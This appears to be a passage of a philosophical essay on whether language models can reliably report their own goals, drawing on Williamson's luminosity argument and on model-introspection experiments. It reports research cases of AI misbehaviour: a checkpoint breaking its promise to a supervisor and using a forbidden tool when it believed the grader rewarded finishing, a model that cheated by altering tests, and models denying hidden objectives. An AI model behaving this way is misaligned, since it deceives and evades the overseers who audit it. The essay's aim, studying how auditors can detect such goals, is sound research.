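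One example cannot show how strong the trait is, so Højmark and colleagues tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behaviour. They trained two copies of the model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI model writing code, so neither copy can imitate what it has read. If the first copy then writes more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following what it believes the grader rewards over what it believes users prefer.

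The measure is the gap R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f), where R is the share of programs written in style f, G_f means that the grader prefers that style, and D_¬f means that a rival authority prefers the opposite. The measure includes a rival because describing only one authority at a time caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an invented EU regulation favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want them too, and wrote them for that reason. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or treat it as a test.

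The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant access only if it promises never to use that tool. After reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% after reading the reverse. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, a far smaller difference. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its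 promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

Percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. For coding style, the researchers therefore mainly compared log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). The promise-breaking gaps in log-odds are about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one, so the contrast holds on both scales.

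They also found differences of degree in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tasks by altering the tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. A similar pair built on Kimi K2.5 had gaps of 2 and 15 points. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the gpt-oss model took to cheating more strongly than the Kimi model. These figures don't show a point at which a model becomes a reward-seeker.

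A graded average could still come from a trait that is either on or off, since in any single run the model either breaks its promise or keeps it. A late checkpoint might follow the grader whenever it remembers the documents and ignore the grader otherwise, so the gap would partly measure memory. Late checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap very probably still grew, so memory probably does not explain the whole increase. However, on ten of the tasks this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs. Four checkpoints from a single training run also cannot show whether the trait grew smoothly or in jumps.

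Williamson's argument requires only that a path of small steps be possible, and researchers can build one for a network that they can't build for a person. When an adapter gives a model a goal, they can multiply the weights it adds by any factor from 0 to 1, so they could take the model from lacking the goal to having it in a million steps and question it at each one. Wherever they draw the line between lacking the goal and having it, two neighbouring versions of the model with almost identical weights will fall on opposite sides.

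There may be many such lines, because reward-seeking varies with the kind of task. Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown during training. It was 1.000 for short Python tasks and 0.171 for coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. So a model can be well over the line on one kind of task and well under it on another. An auditor can allow for this by asking about a specific kind of task, although there will still be a borderline within that kind.

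A question can also be worded so that the answer doesn't show how strong a goal is. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. When asked which authority it optimised for, each organism named the intended one 99%, 82% and 94% of the time. In 54 scenarios with conflicting preferences, the organisms acted for that authority 67%, 72% and 70% of the time. Their answers were not false, because the question required them to pick one authority, but the answers didn't show how often the organisms would fail to act for it.

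### Which cases are nearby?

Whether an answer could easily have been false depends on which other cases count as similar. The most similar case is the same model answering the same question again. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so its answer can be "yes" once and "no" the next time even though its goal has not changed. Because the goal is the same, a "no" that is true once is true on every repetition. But the model does not know that it is true if the same process would have produced a false "yes" almost as easily, for the same reason that Weatherson's Mr Davis does not know the sum he guessed correctly.

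A change in the question's wording that seems trivial to a reader can have a large effect on a model. Højmark and colleagues also stated the conflict between grader and users, or grader and leadership, directly in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 moved clearly towards the grader when the statement was in the developer's instructions. When it was in the user's message, the gaps were only 17 points against users and 5 against leadership. For o3, the statement's position affected which checkpoint looked more reward-seeking. Five other tests, including one that asked the models directly what they optimised for, gave no consistent order either. Researchers therefore have to measure how close two wordings are for a given model, because they cannot judge this by reading them.

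Neighbouring checkpoints are close if only a few training steps separate them. The early and late o3 checkpoints are more like dawn and noon, with many small changes between them. Small changes to the training data can also leave behaviour nearly unchanged. Højmark and colleagues trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, five times on resampled sets of documents. Any two sets shared more than four fifths of their documents. The five resulting models used comprehensions in 82% to 86% of their programs. This is only one setting, and the heavy overlap makes the agreement less surprising, but it suggests that behaviour need not change greatly when the data is resampled.

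A wholly separate training run is a harder case. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared retrained copies of models on 100 prompts and found that attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, differed more between copies than the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its result. So retrained copies can reach fairly similar intermediate results through rather different parts. Even so, a retrained copy is more like a twin than like the same person a moment later. What it would say about itself seems to have little bearing on whether this model knows its own goal, but it has more bearing on whether a developer's training method dependably produces models that report their goals correctly.

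### Small changes and sudden jumps

The claim that similar states produce similar dispositions to believe rests on ordinary observation in the case of people, but for many networks part of it follows from the mathematics. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed continuous functions, so a small enough change in the weights or activations makes only a small change in the probability of answering yes. Some models are exceptions because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny change can alter which ones are used.

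But "small enough" may mean very small. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. The output hardly changed for long stretches, then changed sharply over a short distance. Randomly initialised networks did not do this, and the boundaries between the stable regions grew sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts fell in different regions, so the regions appear to correspond to differences in meaning.

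A defender of luminosity could take this to suggest that a model's answer also jumps from no to yes as its goal passes the boundary, as in Srinivasan's version of Henrietta, whose confidence leaps at the instant the glass becomes half empty. However, the experiment moved between prompts while the network's weights stayed fixed, and the strength of a trained goal depends on the weights. The jump would also have to fall exactly at the boundary. Ordinary training gives no obvious reason to expect this, because it rewards predicting text or pleasing a grader, and neither requires the model to locate the boundary. If the jump fell elsewhere, the model would be consistently wrong about every case between the jump and the boundary.

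The disposition premise therefore seems likely to hold for the reports of present language models because of how they are trained, but it need not hold for all machines.

### Reading the weights exactly

Unlike a person, a computer can read its own state to the last digit. A program that checks whether 499 is at least 500 has not even a slight tendency to return true. So a model with access to its own weights might seem able to escape Williamson's argument altogether.

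For some conditions, a program can be as reliable close to the boundary as far from it. For example, a program that counts a model's weights can report whether there are more than 70 billion as reliably at 70 billion and one as at 90 billion. This is compatible with the argument as Srinivasan presents it, which does not cover every possible mind.

Goals are different because a list of weights does not show which goals the weights amount to. The weights determine what the model will probably do with any given input. To identify a goal, someone has to examine what the model does over many inputs, decide which inputs matter, and decide how much steering is enough to count as a goal. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are public, but Højmark and colleagues still had to train altered copies of it and count the programs those copies wrote. Srinivasan notes that people can have a similar limitation. Someone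 may be able to hear that French and German sound different without being able to tell that she is hearing French. Likewise, a program can easily distinguish two sets of weights that differ in one digit without being able to determine whether either contains a secret loyalty.

A critic could reply by defining the goal exactly. Suppose a model counts as a reward-seeker if its gap is at least 30 points on a fixed list of 100 Python tasks, and the documents, training procedure and random draws are also fixed. A program could then compute whether a model qualifies, and a model that consulted the program would be right in every case, even when the gap is exactly 30 points. This is a real exception to Williamson's conclusion.

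But it gives an auditor less than she wanted. She was asking the model because she cannot test every situation, and the program classifies behaviour on only 100 tasks. More precision about those tasks will not show whether 30 points on them indicates a goal that would also guide the model in a hospital or a bank. Language models also do not ordinarily answer in this way. A model asked about its goals receives the question as text and produces a reply using habits it learned in training, without running such a program first.

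### A worked example

A made-up example shows what the argument would lead us to expect from an ordinary reporter. Let g be the strength of a goal, from 0 to 1, and count the goal as present from 0.5 upwards. When someone asks the model whether it has the goal, let its chance of answering yes be

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−40(g − 0.5))).

The number 40 sets how steeply the chance rises. It is illustrative, because researchers have so far measured such curves for much simpler states, such as a single concept added to a model's activations. The last column of the table shows a second model whose answers switch at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

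| Strength of goal | Correct answer | Chance of yes, changeover at 0.5 | Chance of yes, changeover at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.45 | no | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.49 | no | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 0.51 | yes | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 0.55 | yes | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 0.65 | yes | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | yes | over 99.9% | 98% |

With the changeover at 0.5, the chance of error at a distance d from the boundary is 1/(1 + exp(40d)). This exceeds 5% when d is less than ln(19)/40, or about 0.074, so by a 5% standard the model is unreliable between roughly 0.43 and 0.57. Its correct answers near the middle of this range are partly luck. At 0.51 it correctly says yes 60% of the time, but it still says yes 40% of the time at 0.49, where the correct answer is no.

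The model's overall error rate depends on how strong its goals usually are. If g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average error is 2 ln(2)/40, or about 3.5%. If g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the average error is about 28%, although the model reports in the same way. In practice, goals might well cluster near the boundary. For example, a developer who trains against an unwanted goal only until tests no longer detect it may leave the goal's strength just below the tests' detection threshold.

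The error rate also depends on the slope. Srinivasan describes Henry, who watches glasses fill and whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full, so he is 20% confident when it is a fifth full. A model whose chance of saying yes equalled g would be wrong 25% of the time if goals were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Replacing 40 with 400 makes the slope steeper, which shrinks the unreliable zone to 0.0074 on each side and the average error to 0.35%, but no finite slope eliminates the zone. Even with 400, the average error is 28% if the goals all lie between 0.495 and 0.505.

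### Can engineers close the zone?

An auditor could ask the question many times and take the majority answer. If the answers are independent, the majority of 101 is correct about 98% of the time at a strength of 0.51. At 0.501, she would need nearly 7,000 answers for the majority to be correct 95% of the time. Developers could make the repetition unnecessary by having the model always give its most probable answer. The smooth curve then becomes a step at 0.5, which eliminates every error in the example.

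This works only because the example puts the changeover exactly on the boundary. If the changeover instead moved with the wording of the question and could fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, half the wordings would give the wrong answer for a goal at the boundary. The error would stay above 5% for goals within 0.045 of the boundary. For the disposition premise not to apply, engineers would have to keep the changeover on the boundary under every similar wording. They could do that only if they could already locate the boundary more precisely than the model does.

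Goldstein and Waxman argue that even an ideally reliable agent would not be luminous. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that she relies on it across nearby cases, and an ideal agent relies on a claim in exactly the nearby cases where it is true. Suppose the nearby cases are those within 0.05 of the model's present strength, all equally likely. At 0.51, the goal is present in 60% of them, so an ideal reporter's confidence is only 0.6. If knowledge requires a confidence of 0.9, the reporter cannot know it has the goal at strengths below 0.54. This argument needs no safety premise and assumes only that knowledge requires high confidence.

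The conclusion follows from their definition, but it should not worry an auditor much. If a reporter outputs "yes" in exactly those nearby cases where the goal is present, it gives her everything she could use, whether or not its answers count as knowledge. But such a reporter is hard to build for a goal that nobody can yet measure exactly.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The model whose answers change at 0.8 errs differently, denying that it has the goal at nearly every strength from 0.5 to 0.8. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is wrong about 30% of the time, and nearly all its errors are false denials. Among models that have the goal, 60% would deny it.

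Williamson's argument does not predict these denials. At a strength of 0.65, the model is far from the boundary, and small differences in its state would not make its "no" true. The remedies for borderline error would not help. A steeper curve would leave the 30% unchanged, and asking the question 101 times would make a wrong majority more certain. Developers would need to move the changeover, for instance by training on examples of models correctly admitting to goals of moderate strength, which Williamson's argument does not rule out.

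One innocent explanation is that the model uses the word "goal" only for something stronger than the auditor has in mind. Their estimates of how strongly the model leans towards an outcome may then match, even though only the auditor calls that leaning a goal. She can check this by asking the model how it would act in particular situations. A less innocent explanation is that training has taught the model to deny having the goal unless it is overwhelming.

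With a model organism, researchers could tell a misplaced threshold from borderline error by turning the adapter up in small steps and repeating the question at each step. Borderline error would produce mixed answers in a narrow band around the strength at which the behaviour crosses the chosen line, whereas a misplaced threshold would produce steady denials well past that point. Researchers can't adjust a single goal this precisely in ordinary models, but measuring behaviour can still help. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 78 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. If a checkpoint like that denied that its beliefs about the grader affected its honesty on such tasks, borderline error would be an unlikely explanation.

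## Can stating an intention make the statement true?

A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, and someone who answers "I'll cook tonight" may be deciding as she speaks. The argument so far has instead treated a goal as something that exists whether or not anyone reports it, so a report can only describe it correctly or incorrectly. A commenter on the Blog of the APA (2018) points out that Williamson's argument assumes that finding out about a fact does not change it, and asks whether this holds for knowledge of one's own actions. If stating an intention helps to create it, a model might be able to make true statements about what it intends without first detecting anything.

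### Beliefs that are part of the state

On a constitutive account of self-knowledge, feeling cold consists partly in believing that one feels cold, so the belief can't outlast the feeling. To resist Williamson, Berker needs only a weak connection of this kind, namely that a person who has considered as carefully as possible whether she feels cold never believes that she does when she doesn't.

He contrasts this with judging the temperature outdoors. A person's senses are inexact, so if she stops believing that it is below freezing at the exact moment this stops being true, she is lucky. Defenders of the constitutive account say that no luck is involved when the belief is about her own feelings. Berker supports them with Ernest Sosa's example of an imaginary being whose beliefs fit together very well but have nothing to do with his experiences. The being believes that he has a splitting headache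 when he has none, and that he is looking at a black cube of coal when his experience is of a round white snowball. Berker thinks that no such being could exist, so there must be some limit to how much beliefs and experiences can differ. He leaves open whether the limit is strict enough to defeat Williamson's argument.

To show how a brain might work this way, Weatherson supposes that a single brain state in Mr Davis, who guessed the sum earlier, is both the feeling of cold and a belief that he feels cold. The feeling and the belief must then end together, so the belief can never be false. Mr Davis can also form a second, more considered belief by attending to the feeling, and Weatherson accepts that Williamson's argument may work against that one. He thinks very few states are like feeling cold in this respect. Knowing where to buy the best Guinness, for example, is not.

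A constitutive connection would undermine the argument from dispositions to believe. That argument depends on a possible case in which the woman has the same sensations as she does after she stops feeling cold, but still believes that she feels cold. If neither the belief nor the feeling can occur without the other, no such case is possible.

### Confidence just past the boundary

The constitutive connection is between the feeling and outright belief, so confidence can still fade gradually. Srinivasan therefore defends Williamson with his principle about degrees of confidence, which she calls confidence-safety. Under this principle, a person doesn't know something if they are almost as confident of it in a very similar case where they would be wrong.

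Even if the woman's belief and her feeling end together, she is still almost as confident a moment later, so her last true belief was not knowledge. This version of the argument requires only that people tend to have similar confidence in similar conditions, and someone who accepts the constitutive account can grant that.

Srinivasan's most persuasive example is a variation on the fake barns. Mirra sees two rows of barns in the distance, the nearer row real and the farther row fake. She needs 70% confidence to believe something. She is 70% confident that the first row is real and 69% confident that the second is. She therefore has no false beliefs about the barns, but it would be odd to say that she knows the first row is real when one more percentage point of confidence would have given her a false belief about the second.

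Stewart Cohen objects that the woman's confidence is not misplaced. At the last moment she feels cold, she only just feels cold and only just believes it, so her confidence seems to fit the facts. Berker adds that even an excellent judge of her own feelings would fail the principle's test. He imagines someone who is nearly certain that she feels cold until just before the feeling ends, and whose confidence then falls very steeply but without a jump. Any such fall passes through values just short of belief, so under confidence-safety she still doesn't know that she feels cold at the last moment.

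The principle still allows her to know that she feels cold for nearly all the time that she does. If "almost as confident" means within five percentage points, and her confidence falls steadily from 100% to 0% in one minute, she lacks this knowledge for only the last three seconds in which she feels cold. Berker therefore exaggerates when he complains that the principle demands perfect reliability.

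A defender of luminosity can also deny that confidence-safety applies to self-knowledge. If feeling cold is just believing, on reflection, that one feels cold, then there is no separate fact for confidence to track, and examples about barns are irrelevant. Srinivasan grants that this position is available, but replies that many philosophers adopted it to save luminosity, so it gives luminosity no independent support. She adds that it makes self-knowledge very different from all other knowledge. Berker offers a more modest fallback. A belief can be justified even if it is false, so Williamson's argument does not show that people who feel cold sometimes lack justification for believing that they do.

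Stating a goal does little to make the statement true, because having a goal does not seem to consist even partly in believing that one has it. In the washing-machine experiment, the model's choices followed its trained weights well before it could state those weights accurately.

### Making up one's mind

Intentions are a better candidate. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

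Richard Moran develops a related idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone who is asked whether she intends to go to a party usually answers by deciding whether to go, rather than by searching for evidence about herself. Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds at the gaming table that the resolution won't stop him unless he renews it. The gambler can say with authority what he has decided, but a friend who knows his record may be better at predicting what he will do.

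Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, argues that Williamson's argument does not apply to some mental activities. He suggests that nobody can deliberate without taking herself to be deliberating. If someone working out the quickest way home judges that the train takes 30 minutes, then loses track of what she is doing, her next thought, that the bus takes an hour, is not part of any deliberation about getting home. Similarly, she counts as judging that something is true, rather than merely supposing it, partly because she takes herself to be judging.

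These activities also lack the gradual change that the cold morning example depends on. A judgment is an event, and the person notices when it is over, so there is no series of imperceptible steps from judging to not judging.

Jenkins considers a way to rebuild such a series. Someone might judge the same thing repeatedly, while her later judgments gradually turn into mere repetitions of the words. If she still took herself to be judging, she would be wrong, and this would threaten her knowledge, a moment earlier, that she was judging. Jenkins replies that such a mistake seems impossible, because if what someone is doing seems to her just like judging, and she takes it to be judging, there are no good grounds for saying that it is something else.

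Jenkins argues that someone can sincerely judge something without coming to believe it, using an example from Christopher Peacocke. A woman sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she does not believe it. The example supports Jenkins's defence, but it also shows how little an auditor could learn from this kind of self-knowledge, because the woman may not know that she is biased even though she knows what she has just concluded.

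Knowledge of what one is doing is harder to defend than knowledge of what one has decided. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, uses Williamson's argument against the view that anyone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing. Suppose someone is holding a heavy door shut while her strength slowly fades, until she is only leaning on it. Just before that point, her belief that she is holding it shut is true but could easily have been false. Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, reply by defending a link between intentional action and knowledge that does not require luminosity. An older example from Donald Davidson challenges even a link of that kind. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally, although he did not know that he was doing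 so.

### A plan in the model's own output

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. So if a model writes that it will run the tests before changing any code, that sentence can make it more likely to run the tests, a little like the way a shopping list guides what a person buys.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers insert text into a model's answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer in all seven rewordings. They then inserted reasoning that favoured the other option, broke it off mid-sentence and let the model continue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer or hedged in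 48.6% of cases and went along with the inserted reasoning in the rest. The model had not chosen the inserted words, so in those cases they changed its answer rather than merely reflecting a preference it already had.

However, the trained preference did not disappear. In each of the eight models tested, the odds that the model would move away from the inserted text were at least 6.5 times as high when the text opposed its usual preference as when the text agreed with it. In one model they were 32 times as high. The questions were also trivial, and a goal that training has reinforced over thousands of tasks might be harder to shift.

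A stated plan can be accurate without causing the behavior it describes. Suppose a model runs the tests first in 95% of tasks when it has written no plan, and in 96% when it has written that it will. The statement is a good prediction but raises the rate by only one percentage point. If the figures were 20% and 90%, the statement would be nearly as accurate, but mostly because writing it changed what the model did. Researchers can tell these cases apart by deleting the plan or replacing it with the opposite one, then letting the model continue.

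Stating an intention can also make the statement true only of what comes later in the same text. The model's weights do not change when it answers a question, and a copy in another conversation never sees the answer. If training put a secret loyalty into the model's weights, answering "I have no hidden objective" does not remove it. At most, the denial makes the model somewhat less likely to act on the loyalty later in that conversation. An auditor who asks about a hidden objective wants a report that fits what the model already tends to do, like the detective's list, but the model may instead give her a statement of intention, like the shopping list.

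Training can override a model's stated intention even within one conversation. The late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise not to use a tool when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. Like the resolution of Sartre's gambler, a model's stated intention can have little effect on what it does next.

Jenkins's defence of self-knowledge does not carry over easily to models. He relies on a person noticing a conscious change when a judgment ends, and nobody has established that anything similar happens in a language model. However, a model can tell quite reliably whether it has stated a plan in writing, because a sentence is either in the text or not, though anyone else who reads the text can tell this too.

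In a long task, a plan's influence on the model might weaken gradually as more text accumulates after it. If so, Williamson's argument would apply to the question "Are you still following your plan?", because there would be a period when the plan was only just guiding the model, and the model would give much the same answer if the plan no longer guided it. This is an inference from Williamson's argument.

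### Words the model did not choose

A model may also form something like an intention before it writes anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that, given open-ended prompts, models trained as assistants had largely settled on a topic before the first token of the reply, while models that had only been pretrained had not. When the researchers began the reply with text on a different topic, the assistant models became less certain about what came next.

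Lindsey tested whether models use such earlier states when they say what they meant. He showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

Next he used concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations. To find the pattern for bread, he recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then became significantly less likely to call the word an accident. In one example it claimed to have meant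 "bread", made up a reason for thinking of the word, and then backed away from it because it was so odd.

Lindsey repeated the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judging the answers. Several controls make the result more convincing:

- Injecting a random concept instead of the matching one showed whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The models' scores count only the drop beyond what this produced.
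- Injecting the matching concept after the word had appeared, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had simply overwritten what it read.

He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed a weaker one. It was strongest when he injected the concept just past halfway through the network's layers, whereas his experiments on detecting injected concepts worked best about two-thirds of the way through.

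These results suggest that the model's answer depends partly on a record of what it was about to say. Lindsey proposes that part of the network compares the word in the answer with the model's earlier prediction and treats a mismatch as an accident. An answer produced this way is grounded in an earlier state of the model. It can still be false, as it was here, because Lindsey produced the word "bread", not the injected pattern. The model also could not make its answer true by giving it, since the question was about something that had already happened.

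The experiment has limits. Lindsey used a single wording of the question, and models never encounter injected concepts in ordinary use. The injected patterns may also carry meanings other than the intended word. Most importantly, an intention to say one word is far simpler than a plan for a long task, and simpler still than a goal that shapes behaviour across many tasks.

Models are also not very good at recognising words that someone else has put into their answers. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, it recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it recognised 95% of the inserted reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how they asked. Other answers about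 authorship seem to have depended on the quality of the work, since Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written the record of a programming task if the task had succeeded.

Recognising inserted words and resisting them were largely separate. Wang and colleagues inserted roughly the first 25 words of an answer by Claude Opus 4.5. In 28% of cases, the model followed the inserted position but afterwards said that the words were not its own. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference but claimed the inserted words as its own.

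## How strong must an internal state be before a model can report it?

Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" shows that an internal state can change what a model says about itself, but not how strong the state has to be. Psychologists use signal detection theory to answer the same question about faint lights and quiet sounds. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales proposes that the theory also describes human introspection.

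### A signal in noise

Suppose someone looks down a dark alley to see whether a man is there. Her visual system's internal response tends to be stronger when he is, but it varies randomly from one look to the next, so an empty alley sometimes produces a stronger response than an occupied one. She therefore needs a threshold, called a criterion in signal detection theory, and says yes when the response exceeds it. Saying yes when the man is there is a hit, and saying no is a miss. Saying yes when the alley is empty is a false alarm.

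How often she is right depends partly on her sensitivity, which is how far apart the two kinds of response are compared with the noise. Turning on a lamp improves her sensitivity. Her accuracy also depends on her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. If she has heard that a robber is nearby, she will say yes on weaker evidence, which produces more hits and more false alarms even though she sees no better than before.

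In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An observer with 50% hits and 2% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.1. So does an observer with 86% hits and 16% false alarms, who says yes much more readily but is no better at telling the two situations apart.

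Morales replaces the man in the alley with an experience such as pain. A severe toothache produces a strong introspective response, so the patient almost always judges correctly that she is in pain. After a painkiller, the response to the remaining faint ache may fall below her criterion, so that she sincerely says the pain has gone. A patient who knows that painkillers take hours to work may have a lower criterion and correctly report the same ache. An anaesthetised patient who is afraid of the drill may have a false alarm and mistake its vibration for pain.

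Morales thinks Williamson and Srinivasan, among others, have argued convincingly against the view that rational people automatically know their own mental states. He adds that no one can assess such a view without specifying how intense the state is.

Signal detection theory also suggests a way to measure a margin for error, although the link to Williamson's argument is an inference. The earlier worked example assumed how steeply the chance of a yes rose near the boundary. In signal detection theory, that steepness depends on the noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, measured in the same units as the state's strength, and the criterion lies exactly on the boundary. The chance of error then drops below 5% once the state is about 1.64σ from the boundary. An experimenter can estimate σ, and so the width of the unreliable zone, by varying the state's strength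 and counting the yes answers. The 5% cutoff is a convention, because Williamson does not define knowledge by an error rate.

### Low, middle and excessive strength

A researcher can directly set the strength of an internal state in a language model. Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He made patterns for 50 words the same way as the one for "bread". He multiplied each pattern by a number, the injection strength, and added the result at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

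He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported the injection, and then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at strength 2 and about as many at strength 4. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 3% rate would produce no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in twenty.

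At low injection strengths, the model usually said it detected nothing. It also failed to report some concepts at strengths that were high enough for others, and it was best at reporting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Sometimes a concept affected the model's answer even though the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

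Very strong injections made the reports worse. Injected with "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it said fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. The injection disrupts the same network that has to give the report, so a stronger signal is not always easier to detect, contrary to the simple theory. The model can report the concept only within a limited range of strengths, and even then most attempts fail.

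What the model is asked also matters. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Just two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Why the usual answer is no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, leads the model to report an injection. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with strength 4. The model reported an injection in about 39% of these trials and in none of the trials without one.

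The researchers broke the network's activity down into a large number of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. Features they call gates push the model towards answering no and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each contributes very little, but together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to stop giving its default answer of no.

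Macar and colleagues tested this account by resetting the most important gates during an injection to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism that produces these reports, but not all of it.

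The gates work much like a criterion, and they seem to develop in the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. The stages that made its answers reliable also made it reluctant to say yes. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the activity pattern associated with refusal. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

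A lower threshold for answering "yes" could explain this whole change. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, a shift that raises hits from 10.8% to 63.8% would raise false alarms from about 0.1% to 7.3%, and 0.1% is easy to mistake for zero. The researchers also trained a single vector to add to the model's activations. On concepts not used to train the vector, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The original model could therefore have reported much of what it missed, and its "no" was weak evidence that nothing was there.

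### Detecting something without knowing what

An auditor who asks about a hidden objective wants to know what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, counting only coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept.

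Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content, we would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, it seems to have detected that something was unusual and then named a default concept.

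In another test, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have already replied to the instructions with the concept's name, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4, which suggests that detecting and naming depend on partly separate processes. Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the layers involved.

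Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so Lederman and Mahowald focused on the settings where this didn't happen. At one of these, the injected model still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so it probably does detect some of them, but part of the detection rate may arise because injection makes the model more willing to accept strange suggestions.

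### Noise and comparisons of strength

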